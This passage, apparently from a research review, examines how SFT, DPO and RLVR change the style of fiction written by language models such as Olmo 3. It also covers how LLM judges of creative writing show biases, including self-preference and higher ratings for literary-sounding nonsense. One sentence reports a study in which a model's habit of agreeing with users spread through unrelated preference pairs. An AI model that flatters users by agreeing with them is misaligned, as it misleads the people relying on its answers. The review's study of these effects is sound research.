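A(y₁)B(y₂) / [A(y₁)B(y₂) + A(y₂)B(y₁)],

where A(y) and B(y) are the probabilities that each model gives to answer y. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of r(y) = log(A(y)/B(y)). Putting that reward into the optimum for preference tuning gives

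π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (A(y)/B(y))^(1/β).

DPO moves the tuned model towards whatever the preferred answers, written by Qwen3 32B, contain more often than the rejected answers, written by Qwen3 0.6B. If both models put a lighthouse in 12% of their stories, and the stories are otherwise alike, DPO shouldn't make lighthouses more common. If the 0.6B model used them in 20% of its stories, DPO would make them rarer. Hamilton and Mimno counted the core words only in the preferred answers, so their 8.0% for DPO doesn't show whether training made those words more or less common.

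Two findings suggest that the contrast between preferred and rejected answers matters. Ettinger and colleagues report that further SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made their model worse, but that the same material improved it when paired with worse answers from the small model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a different habit, agreeing with the user, and reports that it spread through pairs unrelated to agreement. One measure of the habit was 38.1 when Qwen3 32B's answers were preferred over the 0.6B model's, and 0.6 when the experimenters swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

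Developers may not know what style differences their pairs contain. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which introduced this way of building pairs, reports that a manual inspection of answers from two smaller Qwen models found no single way in which the larger model's answers were always better. No one appears to have compared the two Qwen3 models' stories for tone, sentence length and stock imagery. Such a comparison would show what Olmo 3 could have learned about fiction from its pairs.

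### Do annotators pass on their own English?

People can also influence the style of post-training data by writing example answers or choosing between answers. A popular theory holds that chatbots overuse "delve" because companies hired annotators in Nigeria, where the word is more common. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for a wider influence of Nigerian English by comparing Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, released a year later. Between the two releases, the data company Scale AI cut off Nigerian workers' access to its annotation platform. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, but Meta hasn't confirmed who annotated its data.

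Chooi had the base and chat versions of both models answer the same general prompts, then compared the frequency of each pair of adjacent words in their answers with its frequency in Nigerian and US texts. Chooi measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no word pairs.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
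|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The difference grew by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and shrank by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. Both chat models moved away from both kinds of English after post-training, but Llama 2 moved slightly less far from the Nigerian texts than from the US ones. Chooi describes this as Llama 2 moving towards Nigerian English, which is true only relative to US English. The paper gives no margin of error for these small changes.

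Chooi also found that Llama 2's chat model tended to write "it is" and "is not" where Llama 3.1's wrote "it's", and linked this to a preference for formal English in Nigeria. But Meta may instead have wanted a less formal assistant by 2024. The two collections of human texts may also differ in genre, since the word pairs typical of the US texts include "I was" and "and then", which are common in stories and blogs anywhere. The Llama 3.1 chat model used "delve" 12 times and the Llama 2 chat model used it seven times, in similar amounts of text. Chooi rightly draws no conclusion from so few cases.

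The study therefore gives little reason to think that annotators' dialect shaped either model, and it doesn't cover fiction. It also can't separate the effect of annotators' choices from that of the example answers, because Meta may have changed its SFT data between the two generations. Chooi suggests a cleaner experiment, in which researchers give identical base models the same SFT and then tune them on the choices of annotators from different English-speaking countries.

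## At which training stage does the style appear?

Comparing checkpoints from a single training run shows when a model's style changed. If its stories vary a lot after SFT but resemble one another after DPO, the change happened during DPO, because both checkpoints share the same architecture, pretraining and SFT. Comparing two companies' models can't show this, since almost everything about them may differ.

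Knowing when a style appears isn't enough to identify its cause. DPO introduces new prompts, new answers and a new objective, any of which could change a model's prose. If Olmo 3's stories became gentler during DPO, the cause could be the prose of the Qwen model that wrote many of the preferred answers, the contrast with the smaller model's answers, or the amount of training.

Each stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced. If SFT has removed most of the anger from a model's fiction, DPO has little left to remove, even if DPO alone would have removed just as much. A style that first appears at SFT may already have been latent in the base model, as Fortier and colleagues argue for stock metaphors.

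### Variety and quality

Earlier studies mostly compared two points in training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) found less varied output after RLHF than after SFT. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that base models did better than their aligned versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing.

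Shypula and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that aligned models can produce more diverse writing than base models when only outputs of adequate quality are counted. Suppose a base model writes ten different stories, of which only three are coherent, and an aligned model writes ten coherent stories that share five plots. The base model's stories are more varied overall, but the aligned model gives a reader five usable plots instead of three.

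The same objection applies to style. A measure of spread counts a base model's output as varied whether that is because the model can write in many voices or because it sometimes produces lists of links and paragraphs that never end.

### Four checkpoints and three kinds of fiction

Li and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of when the style appears. They followed one 32-billion-parameter model through four checkpoints: the Olmo 3 base model, then Olmo 3.1 Instruct after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR. They cut human stories off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of their sentences, had each checkpoint write five continuations from every cut, and compared these with the original ending.

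They used 3,023 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019, 230 that 28 recruited writers wrote in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can post fiction. The workshop writers worked from prompts, and each of their stories went through peer feedback, revision and approval by a workshop leader.

One of the group's three measures was how evenly a story moves between subjects. They converted each sentence into an embedding, measured the distance between neighbouring embeddings, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. If the bus driver's story stays with the wallet for four sentences and then cuts to the funeral, the distances might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.7, which gives a ratio of about 0.36. A version that moves gradually towards the funeral, with four distances of 1.1, covers the same total distance but has a ratio of zero.

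For emotion, the group used a classifier to give each sentence one of 28 labels, then combined the labels into families. "Conflict" in their results means anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, so it describes feelings, not plot events. For style, they averaged the style embeddings of the sentences in each continuation and measured how widely these averages spread across stories.

The continuations of *New Yorker* stories changed as follows:

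| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in topic jumps, compared with human | – | −8.0% | −15.1% | −22.2% | −22.2% |
| Variance of style, as a multiple of human | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Conflict, share of sentences | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |

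The final model's average jump between subjects is slightly larger than the human one (1.167 versus 1.133), but its jumps vary less (a standard deviation of 0.095 versus 0.117). To test whether this difference came from the order of events, Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each continuation. Shuffling lowered the ratio of standard deviation to mean by 0.023 for human authors (from 0.104) and by only 0.005 for the final model (from 0.081), so about four fifths of the difference between them comes from sentence order. Human authors stay with a subject and then break away from it, and the final model does this much less.

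The base model writes more sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity than humans do, and the final, tuned model writes fewer. Sadness and fear are rare in the base model's continuations but slightly more common in the final model's than in human writing, at 10.9% and 10.3% of sentences compared with 8.6% and 8.0%. So the final model's fiction has less anger and curiosity but still has melancholy, which fits the hushed manner that readers complain about.

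The classifier agreed with GPT-5.5's reference labels on only 66% of test sentences. If it makes the same errors on human and model text, those errors should shrink the measured differences between them, not create them. Li and colleagues simulated this and found that errors of this size would roughly halve a real gap.

The final model's style also varied less than human style when measured with simple counts, such as commas, word length and dialogue markers, instead of embeddings. Its variance on these counts was 0.73 times the human level, compared with 0.52 in the table.

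### How odd is the base model's text?

The base model's figures for *The New Yorker* should be read with more caution. Its continuations average about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors and 15 for the final model. Some of the base model's text may be barely punctuated, and some may not be fiction.

The excess of conflict also supports this, because it appears only with *The New Yorker*. The base model's share of conflict was close to the human authors' share for both the workshop stories (12.2% and 11.2%) and StoryStar (9.7% and 9.9%). Li and colleagues suggest that the web contains too much emotionally marked writing, but that should have raised the share of conflict for all three sources. The excess of surprise and curiosity does appear in all three.

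The sampling temperature may also have widened the base model's range. Li and colleagues set it to 1.2, which raises the probability of unlikely tokens above what the model assigns. They used the same setting for every checkpoint, but it probably changes a base model's output more, because a base model already spreads its probability over more tokens.

The base model's sixfold variance therefore depends heavily on how many sentences go into each average. When the group averaged over eight sentences, to allow for the base model's short continuations, its variance fell to 2.50 times the human level. The figures for SFT, DPO and RLVR were then 0.44, 0.27 and 0.29 times the human level. The order of the stages stays the same, but the gap between the base model and the later stages shrinks considerably.

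### The prompt changes along with the training

The interface confound also affects these figures, because only the later checkpoints received an instruction to continue the story to a conclusion in the same tone, style and voice. The first step in the table therefore combines two changes:

The style difference between the SFT model with a chat prompt and the base model with only a story is the sum of two differences. The first is between the base model with an instruction and the same model with only a story, so only the prompt changes. The second is between the SFT model with a chat prompt and the base model with an instruction, so both the model and the prompt change.

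The first term on the right is the effect of the prompt, and the second is closer to the effect of training. To separate them, Li and colleagues ran the base model again with the instruction in front of the story as plain text. They recalculated everything on matched stories, so some figures differ from those above. In the table below, "charged" sentences are those with conflict, surprise or curiosity.

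| Measure and source | Human | Base, story only | Base with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic jumps, *New Yorker* | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Topic jumps, workshop | 0.095 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Topic jumps, StoryStar | 0.107 | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Charged sentences, *New Yorker* | 41.0% | 79.0% | 68.9% | 36.5% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
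| Charged sentences, workshop | 25.4% | 44.6% | 46.2% | 23.3% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Charged sentences, StoryStar | 22.6% | 37.1% | 37.0% | 31.3% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Style variance, *New Yorker* | 1.00 | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Style variance, workshop | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Style variance, StoryStar | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

With the instruction, the base model's topic jumps are about as uneven as the human ones in all three sources, so its 8% shortfall in the first table probably comes from the bare prompt and not from pretraining. Prompting explains little of the change in emotion, because even with the instruction the base model writes far more charged *New Yorker* sentences than the SFT model.

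For *The New Yorker*, the instruction alone reduced style variance from 3.02 to 0.70, and SFT then reduced it to 0.52. On a logarithmic scale, the instruction accounts for about 83% of the fall between the bare base model and the SFT model. It would therefore be wrong to read the drop from 6.03 to 0.84 as the effect of SFT. For the other two sources, the instruction hardly changed the variance.

This control only partly solves the problem, because the base model was trained on little or no text with chat markers and may process the instruction as part of a web page rather than as a request. Comparing two post-trained versions of the same base model under one prompt would avoid this problem.

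The prompt can have a large effect on a model's style without any further training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with two system prompts, the hidden instructions that precede a user's message. One was a short request to continue the text in the same style, and the other was the long prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, which describes the assistant. With the long prompt, the model's style changed so much that a clustering method grouped its texts with those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o rather than with those it wrote under the short prompt.

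The same study compared GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, where it continues a text, with the chat version. Humour, mystery, romance and general fiction shifted on the two dimensions that describe how involved and how narrative a text is, while journalism and academic prose hardly changed. Both versions had been through RLHF, so the difference may come as much from the chat format as from alignment training.

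### Is it only good editing?

Li and colleagues consider a more flattering interpretation of their results, that post-training may edit the base model's wild drafts into disciplined prose. Human editors also cut excess emotion, smooth erratic transitions and make a style consistent.

One of their two replies is that an editor would bring the text closer to the human level, whereas the tuned model overshoots that level and ends up farther from it than the base model was. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and barely. The base model was 15.5 percentage points below the human share, and the final model is 16.4 points above it. For conflict, the distance shrank from 26.7 points to 12.3, and for surprise and curiosity from 11.5 to 8.0.

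After SFT, charged sentences made up 36.6% of the *New Yorker* continuations, not far below the human 41.0%. DPO then lowered the share to 22.0%, moving it further from the human level.

They also reply that *The New Yorker* shows what professional editing produces, and that post-training moves the models away from its prose. They measured this with a distance between two collections of sentence styles, which is zero when the collections match. The distance from the magazine's prose rose from 0.245 for the base model to 0.516 for the final one. This is good evidence that post-training doesn't imitate that magazine's editors.

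But the distance from the workshop stories fell from 0.088 to 0.018, and those stories had also been through feedback and revision. Post-training could resemble an editor who prefers clear, competent popular fiction. Editing does not easily explain why the final model's style barely varies with its source. The human collections were up to 0.61 apart in style, while the final model's continuations of them were at most 0.01 apart. An editor making light changes would have left more of that difference, especially when instructed to keep the original's style and voice.

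To see whether other models change in the same way, Li and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model continued stories from all three sources, which gives nine comparisons. Charged sentences became less common and topic jumps more even in all nine, although some changes were tiny. For *The New Yorker*, the emotion results were:

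| Model | Human | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 41.0% | 67.6% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 68.4% | 35.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.1% | 55.1% | 32.8% |

(The human figures differ because the group matched the stories separately for each model.)

Post-training reduces charged emotion in these three families, but all three tuned models end within about two points of the human level. The undershoot therefore appears to be specific to Olmo's training.

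Style varies even more between model families. Variance across stories fell in five of the nine comparisons and rose in the other four. It rose from 0.75 to 1.35 times the human level in Llama's continuations of the workshop stories, and fell from 0.47 to 0.09 times the human level in Gemma's continuations of the *New Yorker* stories. All three base models also varied less than human authors on *The New Yorker*, so the wide variation of Olmo's base model isn't typical either.

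No readers evaluated the stories. Li and colleagues make no claim about whether the stories are worse, and they describe a reader study as the most important next step. A typical jump between sentences lies roughly between 1.02 and 1.25 in human stories and between 1.07 and 1.26 in the final model's. These ranges overlap heavily, which makes a reader study especially necessary. Readers might feel the difference over several pages as a loss of tension, or they might not notice it. The change in emotion seems large enough to notice, but some readers may prefer the calmer version.

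### What the base model keeps

Other comparisons can't show at which stage the style changes, but they show how much closer to human writing a base model can be. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B matched human style best in English. Its continuations differed from the human-written ones about as much as the second half of a human text differs from the first.

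An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, coming close to human authors on a dimension where most tuned models did badly. Human writers often rely on the situation to make a reference clear, with words such as "here" or "then", whereas the tuned models tended to spell the reference out. The study treats davinci-002 as a fairly clean example of a model from before alignment, because its developers had not trained it on other language models' output.

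The base models in this study only continued the first 500 words, while the tuned models also received an instruction, so the confound is present here too. It is less serious than usual because the long sample gave both kinds of model plenty of the author's style to follow. No true base model produced usable text in Czech, so the advantage has been shown only for English.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared human texts with continuations of their openings by base and aligned versions of models such as Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. The human texts came from five genres, including short stories from Reddit. The researchers kept only model continuations within 20% of the length of the human continuation. They also filtered out degenerate base texts, which partly answers the objection about quality.

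Their first measure is word-for-word overlap with human writing. For each word in a text, they found the longest passage starting at that word that also occurs in an index of about 600 billion tokens, mostly from before 2023, and averaged the lengths. For fiction, the average was 10.27 words for human authors, 6.76 for base models and 5.16 for aligned models. The order was the same in all five genres.

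The human figure is probably inflated. The index includes Reddit posts from the years when these stories appeared, so the stories may partly match copies of themselves. The comparison between base and aligned models doesn't have this problem, and overlap is 24% lower in the aligned models. They use fewer sequences that people have already written, but this doesn't necessarily mean they write less naturally. A story can score high because it is made of common phrases or because it drifts into the standard text at the bottom of a web page.

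The second measure is how often AI detectors flag a text. Pangram, the most accurate detector in the group's tests, flagged 9.2% of base outputs and 98.5% of aligned ones. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. So these two detectors respond to something that post-training adds or strengthens, rather than to machine-written text in general. Part of the gap may reflect how companies build detectors, since most of the machine text they need to catch comes from assistants. Even so, this evidence that post-training changes style is much stronger than the evidence against it from Mahapatra's four pairs of models.

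The base and aligned models again had different prompts. The base model received "The following is a short story", followed by about 100 tokens of the original. The aligned model received a request to write a story on a given idea, beginning with about the first 50 tokens of the original. It therefore had about half as much of the author's prose to work from, and no instruction to match the style.

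As a control, Anand and colleagues gave three aligned models the same raw text as their base versions. The aligned models' text was still flagged more often than the base models', by 50.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and 89.9 for Gemma 2 9B. When the prompts differed, the average gap on Pangram was 89 points. If the control figures also come from Pangram, the difference in prompts explains much of the gap for Llama and Qwen and almost none for Gemma. The control is imperfect because the aligned models wrote noticeably worse when given raw text.

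Anand and colleagues also changed the aligned models' internal activity and found that detection rates fell sharply for many of the models. This suggests that part of the style has an identifiable basis inside the model. They don't attribute the style to any one part of post-training, since instruction data, preference objectives, safety policies and formatting conventions could all contribute.

### What SFT, DPO and RLVR each add

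Olmo's checkpoints allow a more precise answer for one model. The fairest starting point is the base model given the instruction. Relative to that, SFT accounts for about two thirds of the total evening-out of topic jumps for *The New Yorker*, slightly less for StoryStar and all of it for the workshop stories. DPO accounts for the rest in the first two.

The timing of the emotional change depends on the source. SFT accounts for about two thirds of the fall in emotionally charged sentences for *The New Yorker* and over four fifths for the workshop stories, but only 28% for StoryStar, where most of the fall comes with DPO. In the *New Yorker* continuations, conflict drops below the human level at SFT, while surprise and curiosity stay above it until DPO cuts them almost in half.

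DPO's clearest effect is to reduce stylistic variety. The best evidence is the variance among the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote from the same *New Yorker* opening, which was 0.83 times the base model's after SFT, 0.37 times after DPO and 0.43 times after RLVR. The SFT and DPO models had the same prompt and wrote texts of similar length, so neither prompt nor length can explain the drop between them.

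The results for variety across different stories are less uniform. For *The New Yorker*, SFT and DPO reduced it by similar amounts, and for the workshop stories, SFT reduced it more than DPO did. For StoryStar, SFT raised it from 1.01 to 1.45 times the human level, and DPO then reduced it to 0.31. The exact figures are uncertain because there are only 100 StoryStar stories, but the fall at DPO is far larger than the margin of error.

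Li and colleagues found that DPO strongly affected style, while Fortier and colleagues, who measured meaning, found that it made Olmo 3's answers only slightly more alike. Both results would hold if DPO taught the model to tell different stories in the same style.

If Olmo 3.1 Instruct follows the recipe of Olmo 3 Instruct, its SFT checkpoint also includes the Think model's earlier fine-tuning, so some of its difference from the base model could come from reasoning data.

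RLVR changed very little after DPO. Topic jumps stayed the same, charged sentences fell by about one point, and stylistic variety rose slightly on most measures. But RLVR started from a model whose variety DPO had already reduced, so reinforcement learning could still have a larger effect on fiction when it comes first. Taking the same measurements on Apertus 1.5, where reinforcement learning comes before DPO, could show whether variety falls at DPO or at whichever of the two stages comes first.

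## How can an evaluation tell the writer's preference from the judge's?

Many evaluations of model-written fiction depend on a grader, and the grader's taste can pass for the tested model's. Suppose a model writes the bus driver's story ornately half the time and plainly half the time, and a research group keeps only the versions that an LLM judge accepts as good. If the judge accepts ornate versions four times as often as plain ones, 80% of the kept stories are ornate. A model that writes ornately 80% of the time would produce the same collection with a judge that accepts both styles equally often. In general,

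odds of ornate among kept stories = odds in the model's output × (acceptance rate for ornate ÷ acceptance rate for plain).

The kept stories show only the combined effect of the writer's preference and the judge's. To measure each separately, the group would have to count the ornate stories before grading them and test the judge on texts that the model didn't write.

Scores cause the same confusion even without filtering. If a judge gives a model's stories 8 for prose and 6 for plot, the model may write better prose than plots, or the judge may mark prose more generously. Jung and colleagues had models choose from a list partly because scores for finished stories don't separate what a model prefers from what it can do.

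### How often judges agree with trained readers

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark that tests automatic judges on creative writing. Twenty models each wrote five answers to every request, and the requests covered 51 categories, from fairy tales to eulogies. An automated filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant original and fit to publish. A pair of answers entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better one and the scores differed by at least a point. This produced 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

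The group tested 21 judges by how often they chose the annotators' favourite:

| Kind of judge | Number of models | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that only give a score | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8%, 62.6% |
| Reward models that reason before scoring | 3 | about 65% | 50.3%, 81.8% |
| General LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0%, 68.7% |

The paper's abstract reports 81.8% for the reasoning reward models, but only one of the three scored that high, and only in English. The 65% is the average of all three across both languages. Two of the ordinary reward models also have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error.

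A judge with an accuracy near 50% may be guessing, or it may have a consistent taste that matches the annotators' in some pairs and opposes it in others. OpenAI's o3 chose the annotators' favourite in only 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs. A judge that guessed would score between about 46% and 54%, 95% of the time, so o3 seems to have preferred what the annotators disliked. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50%, and their average was about 32%. That category probably had only 23 pairs, since nearly all its scores are multiples of 1/23, but the agreement among judges from several companies suggests a shared preference rather than noise.

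Some of the paper's most dramatic figures also come from the small categories. Ying and colleagues emphasise that one model fell to 18.2% on Chinese poetry, but the scores imply that this category had about 11 pairs, so the model got two right. On fiction, which had many more pairs, the LLM judges averaged about 53% in English and 66% in Chinese. Four annotators worked on the English texts and seven others on the Chinese ones, so the difference could come from the annotators as easily as from the judges.

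The annotators' choices also reflect a taste. Their criteria were creativity, stylistic sophistication and emotional resonance, with no separate criterion for plot. A judge could therefore do well on this benchmark while giving plot almost no weight. The benchmark shows that many judges disagree with the annotators about good writing, but it doesn't show that those judges overvalue style.

The pairs are also less closely matched for length than the paper implies. In English, the standard deviation of length is 1,801.9 for the preferred answers and 593.4 for the rejected ones. These figures would be nearly equal if the two answers in each pair had similar lengths. This affects later work because *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and describes them as length-matched.

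### Do judges reward surface style?

The title of *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of how LLM judges fail in alignment benchmarks, states a common worry about these judges. One response is to correct for style statistically. A researcher can add a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model, which here compares the strengths of the models that wrote the two answers:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + γ × (style of A − style of B).

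The votes then determine both the strengths and γ, the value of the style feature. LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, introduced this kind of correction as "style control". It suits features that a program can count, such as length, headers and bold text, but a hushed tone is much harder to count. The correction can also go wrong if the feature tends to accompany real merit, because γ will then include some of that merit's effect on the votes.

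*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes how Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested OpenAI's models as judges of literary style. He began with three flat sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions with words from categories such as bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The models rated each version out of ten for literary quality.

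The most extreme versions were close to nonsense, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig found that the models consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. Inserting nonsense into an argument could also raise or lower a model's rating of that argument. He had published a similar experiment in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out, and the newer tests extend to GPT-5.4.

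Heilig's experiment is a good model for testing judges because it starts from one scene and changes the words around it. It would be stronger with a human comparison. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, told AFP that he wasn't sure people are so very different from the models. The starting text is also deliberately dull, so some readers might prefer almost any alternative. The results had not been peer-reviewed when AFP reported them.

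A model may respond differently to a published test it has seen before, so each new evaluation needs fresh texts. After the August experiment, GPT began calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which made him suspect that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them.

### Do judges favour text that they find probable?

Wataoka and Takahashi (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that GPT-4 favoured its own writing to a significant degree. They also found that LLM judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text that the judge can easily predict, whether or not the judge had written it. They propose that judges favour their own answers because those answers are familiar.

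This would be the machine counterpart of typicality bias in human raters, and it would inflate the scores of stock stories. A judge trained on much the same data as the writer would process the most predictable lighthouse story most easily and so score it above a more unusual one.

Later studies suggest that familiarity only partly explains judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared a judge's preferences with the difference in perplexity between two answers in different languages. The correlations were only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference among the most familiar quarter of outputs, using a ratio in which 1 means no bias. The ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks, so something besides familiarity must have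 contributed to the bias. It was 1.03 for medical questions, so there was little bias left to explain.

Unlike these results, Heilig's concern fiction, and familiarity explains them poorly, because few models would predict the word "pooling" after "eschaton". The judges may be responding to signs that a text is literary, such as rare nouns and abstract images, even when the particular combination is very improbable. Researchers could easily check whether his sentences are exceptions to the familiarity explanation by measuring their perplexity.

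The label on a text can matter more than who produced it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had models judge sets of choices instead of prose, so no model could recognise its own writing style. In one experiment, some of the labels were false:

| Who actually made the choices | Label names the judge | Label names another model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 5.16 | 4.60 |
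| Another model | 5.09 | 4.52 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.56, while the actual source changed it by less than 0.1. In the experiment without labels, self-preference was not significant once the analysis controlled for the quality of the choices and the judge's severity. A judge that is given or infers the author's name can therefore show a bias that would disappear if the researcher withheld the name.

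### Expert and lay readers

Replacing the LLM judge with people doesn't separate the writer's preference from the judge's, because people also differ in what they prefer. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, 27 of them from MFA programmes, the usual postgraduate training for US fiction writers. The writers and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. Each writer and model received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the excerpt's required content.

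Readers then compared a human and a model excerpt with the same content, without knowing which was which. Three of the writers and five lay readers judged each pair, and each group's verdict was its majority vote. The writers never judged their own work. The lay readers came from a pool of 131 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited online.

In the 150 pairs where the models had only the prompt, the writers preferred the human excerpt 82.7% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, which gave 90 more pairs. In these pairs, the writers preferred the model's excerpt 62% of the time. The lay readers preferred the models' writing in both conditions.

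The same prompted excerpts usually lost with writers and won with lay readers. Anyone who had asked only lay readers would have concluded that the prompted models already wrote better than trained novelists. The reasons each group gave help explain the split. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, and how particular images and sentence structures affected the meaning.

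The writers' reversal probably comes from the change in the models, since the same people judged both sets of excerpts. The comparison isn't exact, because the first set covered 50 authors and three models, and the second 30 authors and one model. The writers also represent one literary culture. They all lived in the United States and were aged 25 to 35, and they may share tastes their programmes taught them. The excerpts are too short to test plot, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge, and the summaries had already set the events.

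What readers are asked also matters. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) note in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that works by language models often get higher ratings than human ones in controlled studies but can still seem generic and hollow. When they controlled for what each reader meant by "kitsch", they found that readers perceived model-written stories as kitschier. A reader could rate a story highly and still call it kitsch, and an evaluation that only has readers pick the better story would miss the second judgment.

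### Crossing plot with style

To measure how much a judge values style, a researcher needs stories that differ in style but not plot, and the reverse. The simplest crossed design provides both by having the researcher write each of two plots in the same two styles.

Suppose that in the strong plot the bus driver keeps the cash and later recognises its owner at the funeral. In the weak plot, he keeps the cash, feels uneasy for a week and forgets about it. A judge gives these invented scores:

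| | Plain | Ornate | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong plot | 7.0 | 7.8 | +0.8 |
| Weak plot | 6.4 | 7.2 | +0.8 |
| Effect of plot | +0.6 | +0.6 | |

Ornate prose raises the score by 0.8 with either plot, and the better plot raises it by 0.6 in either style. The weak plot in ornate prose therefore beats the strong plot in plain prose, 7.2 to 7.0. A researcher who had only those two stories might conclude that the judge can't recognise a good plot. A researcher who had only the strong plot in ornate prose and the weak plot in plain prose would see a gap of 1.4 and might attribute all of it to the plot, which accounts for only 0.6.

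The four scores also show whether the effect of style depends on the plot. If the strong plot in ornate prose had scored 7.2 instead of 7.8, ornate prose would have raised the score by 0.2 with the strong plot and by 0.8 with the weak one. Reporting only the average of 0.5 would hide the more interesting result, that the judge favors ornate prose mainly when the plot is weak.

The judge's effects of 0.8 for style and 0.6 for plot depend on the materials, so by themselves they don't show that it gives more weight to style than to plot. Making the weak plot worse would have raised the plot effect, and making the ornate version less ornate would have lowered the style effect. Human scores for the same four stories provide a baseline. If those scores gave effects of 0.3 for style and 0.9 for plot, the human ratio of style to plot would be 0.33, compared with the judge's 1.33. The judge would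 then weigh style four times as heavily, relative to plot, as these readers do.

Four stories about one bus driver could show only how a judge responds to one funeral and one set of similes. A real test would need dozens of pairs of plots, and its margin of error would have to be based on the number of plots rather than the number of ratings. A thousand ratings of the same four stories would make the estimate for those stories more precise, but wouldn't show whether the result holds for others.

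The same writer should produce all four versions of a pair, because a plain version by a human and an ornate one by a model would differ in more than ornament. If several writers take part, each should write all four. Before anyone scores the texts, readers should list the events in each version to check that each plot has the same events in both styles. Other readers should check that the ornate versions are equally ornate for both plots.

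The same materials can test the writer's preference without a judge. The researcher gives the model each plot as an outline, leaves the style open and counts how often the model writes ornate prose. Human writers working from the same outlines provide the baseline. If the model writes ornate prose 70% of the time and the human writers 40%, the model has a stronger preference for it than they do.

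### Rewriting twice

Writing every combination by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model rewrite existing texts. A model asked to change only the style will usually change other things too. For example, when making an ornate story plain, it might also correct the grammar, even out the rhythm and tidy the ending. The difference in score between the original and the rewrite then includes the effects of all these changes.

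*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves part of this problem by rewriting twice. The model first makes the ornate story plain, then makes the plain version ornate again. The researcher compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's. Because the model wrote both rewrites, both should have the corrected grammar and the tidy ending, so those changes cancel out.

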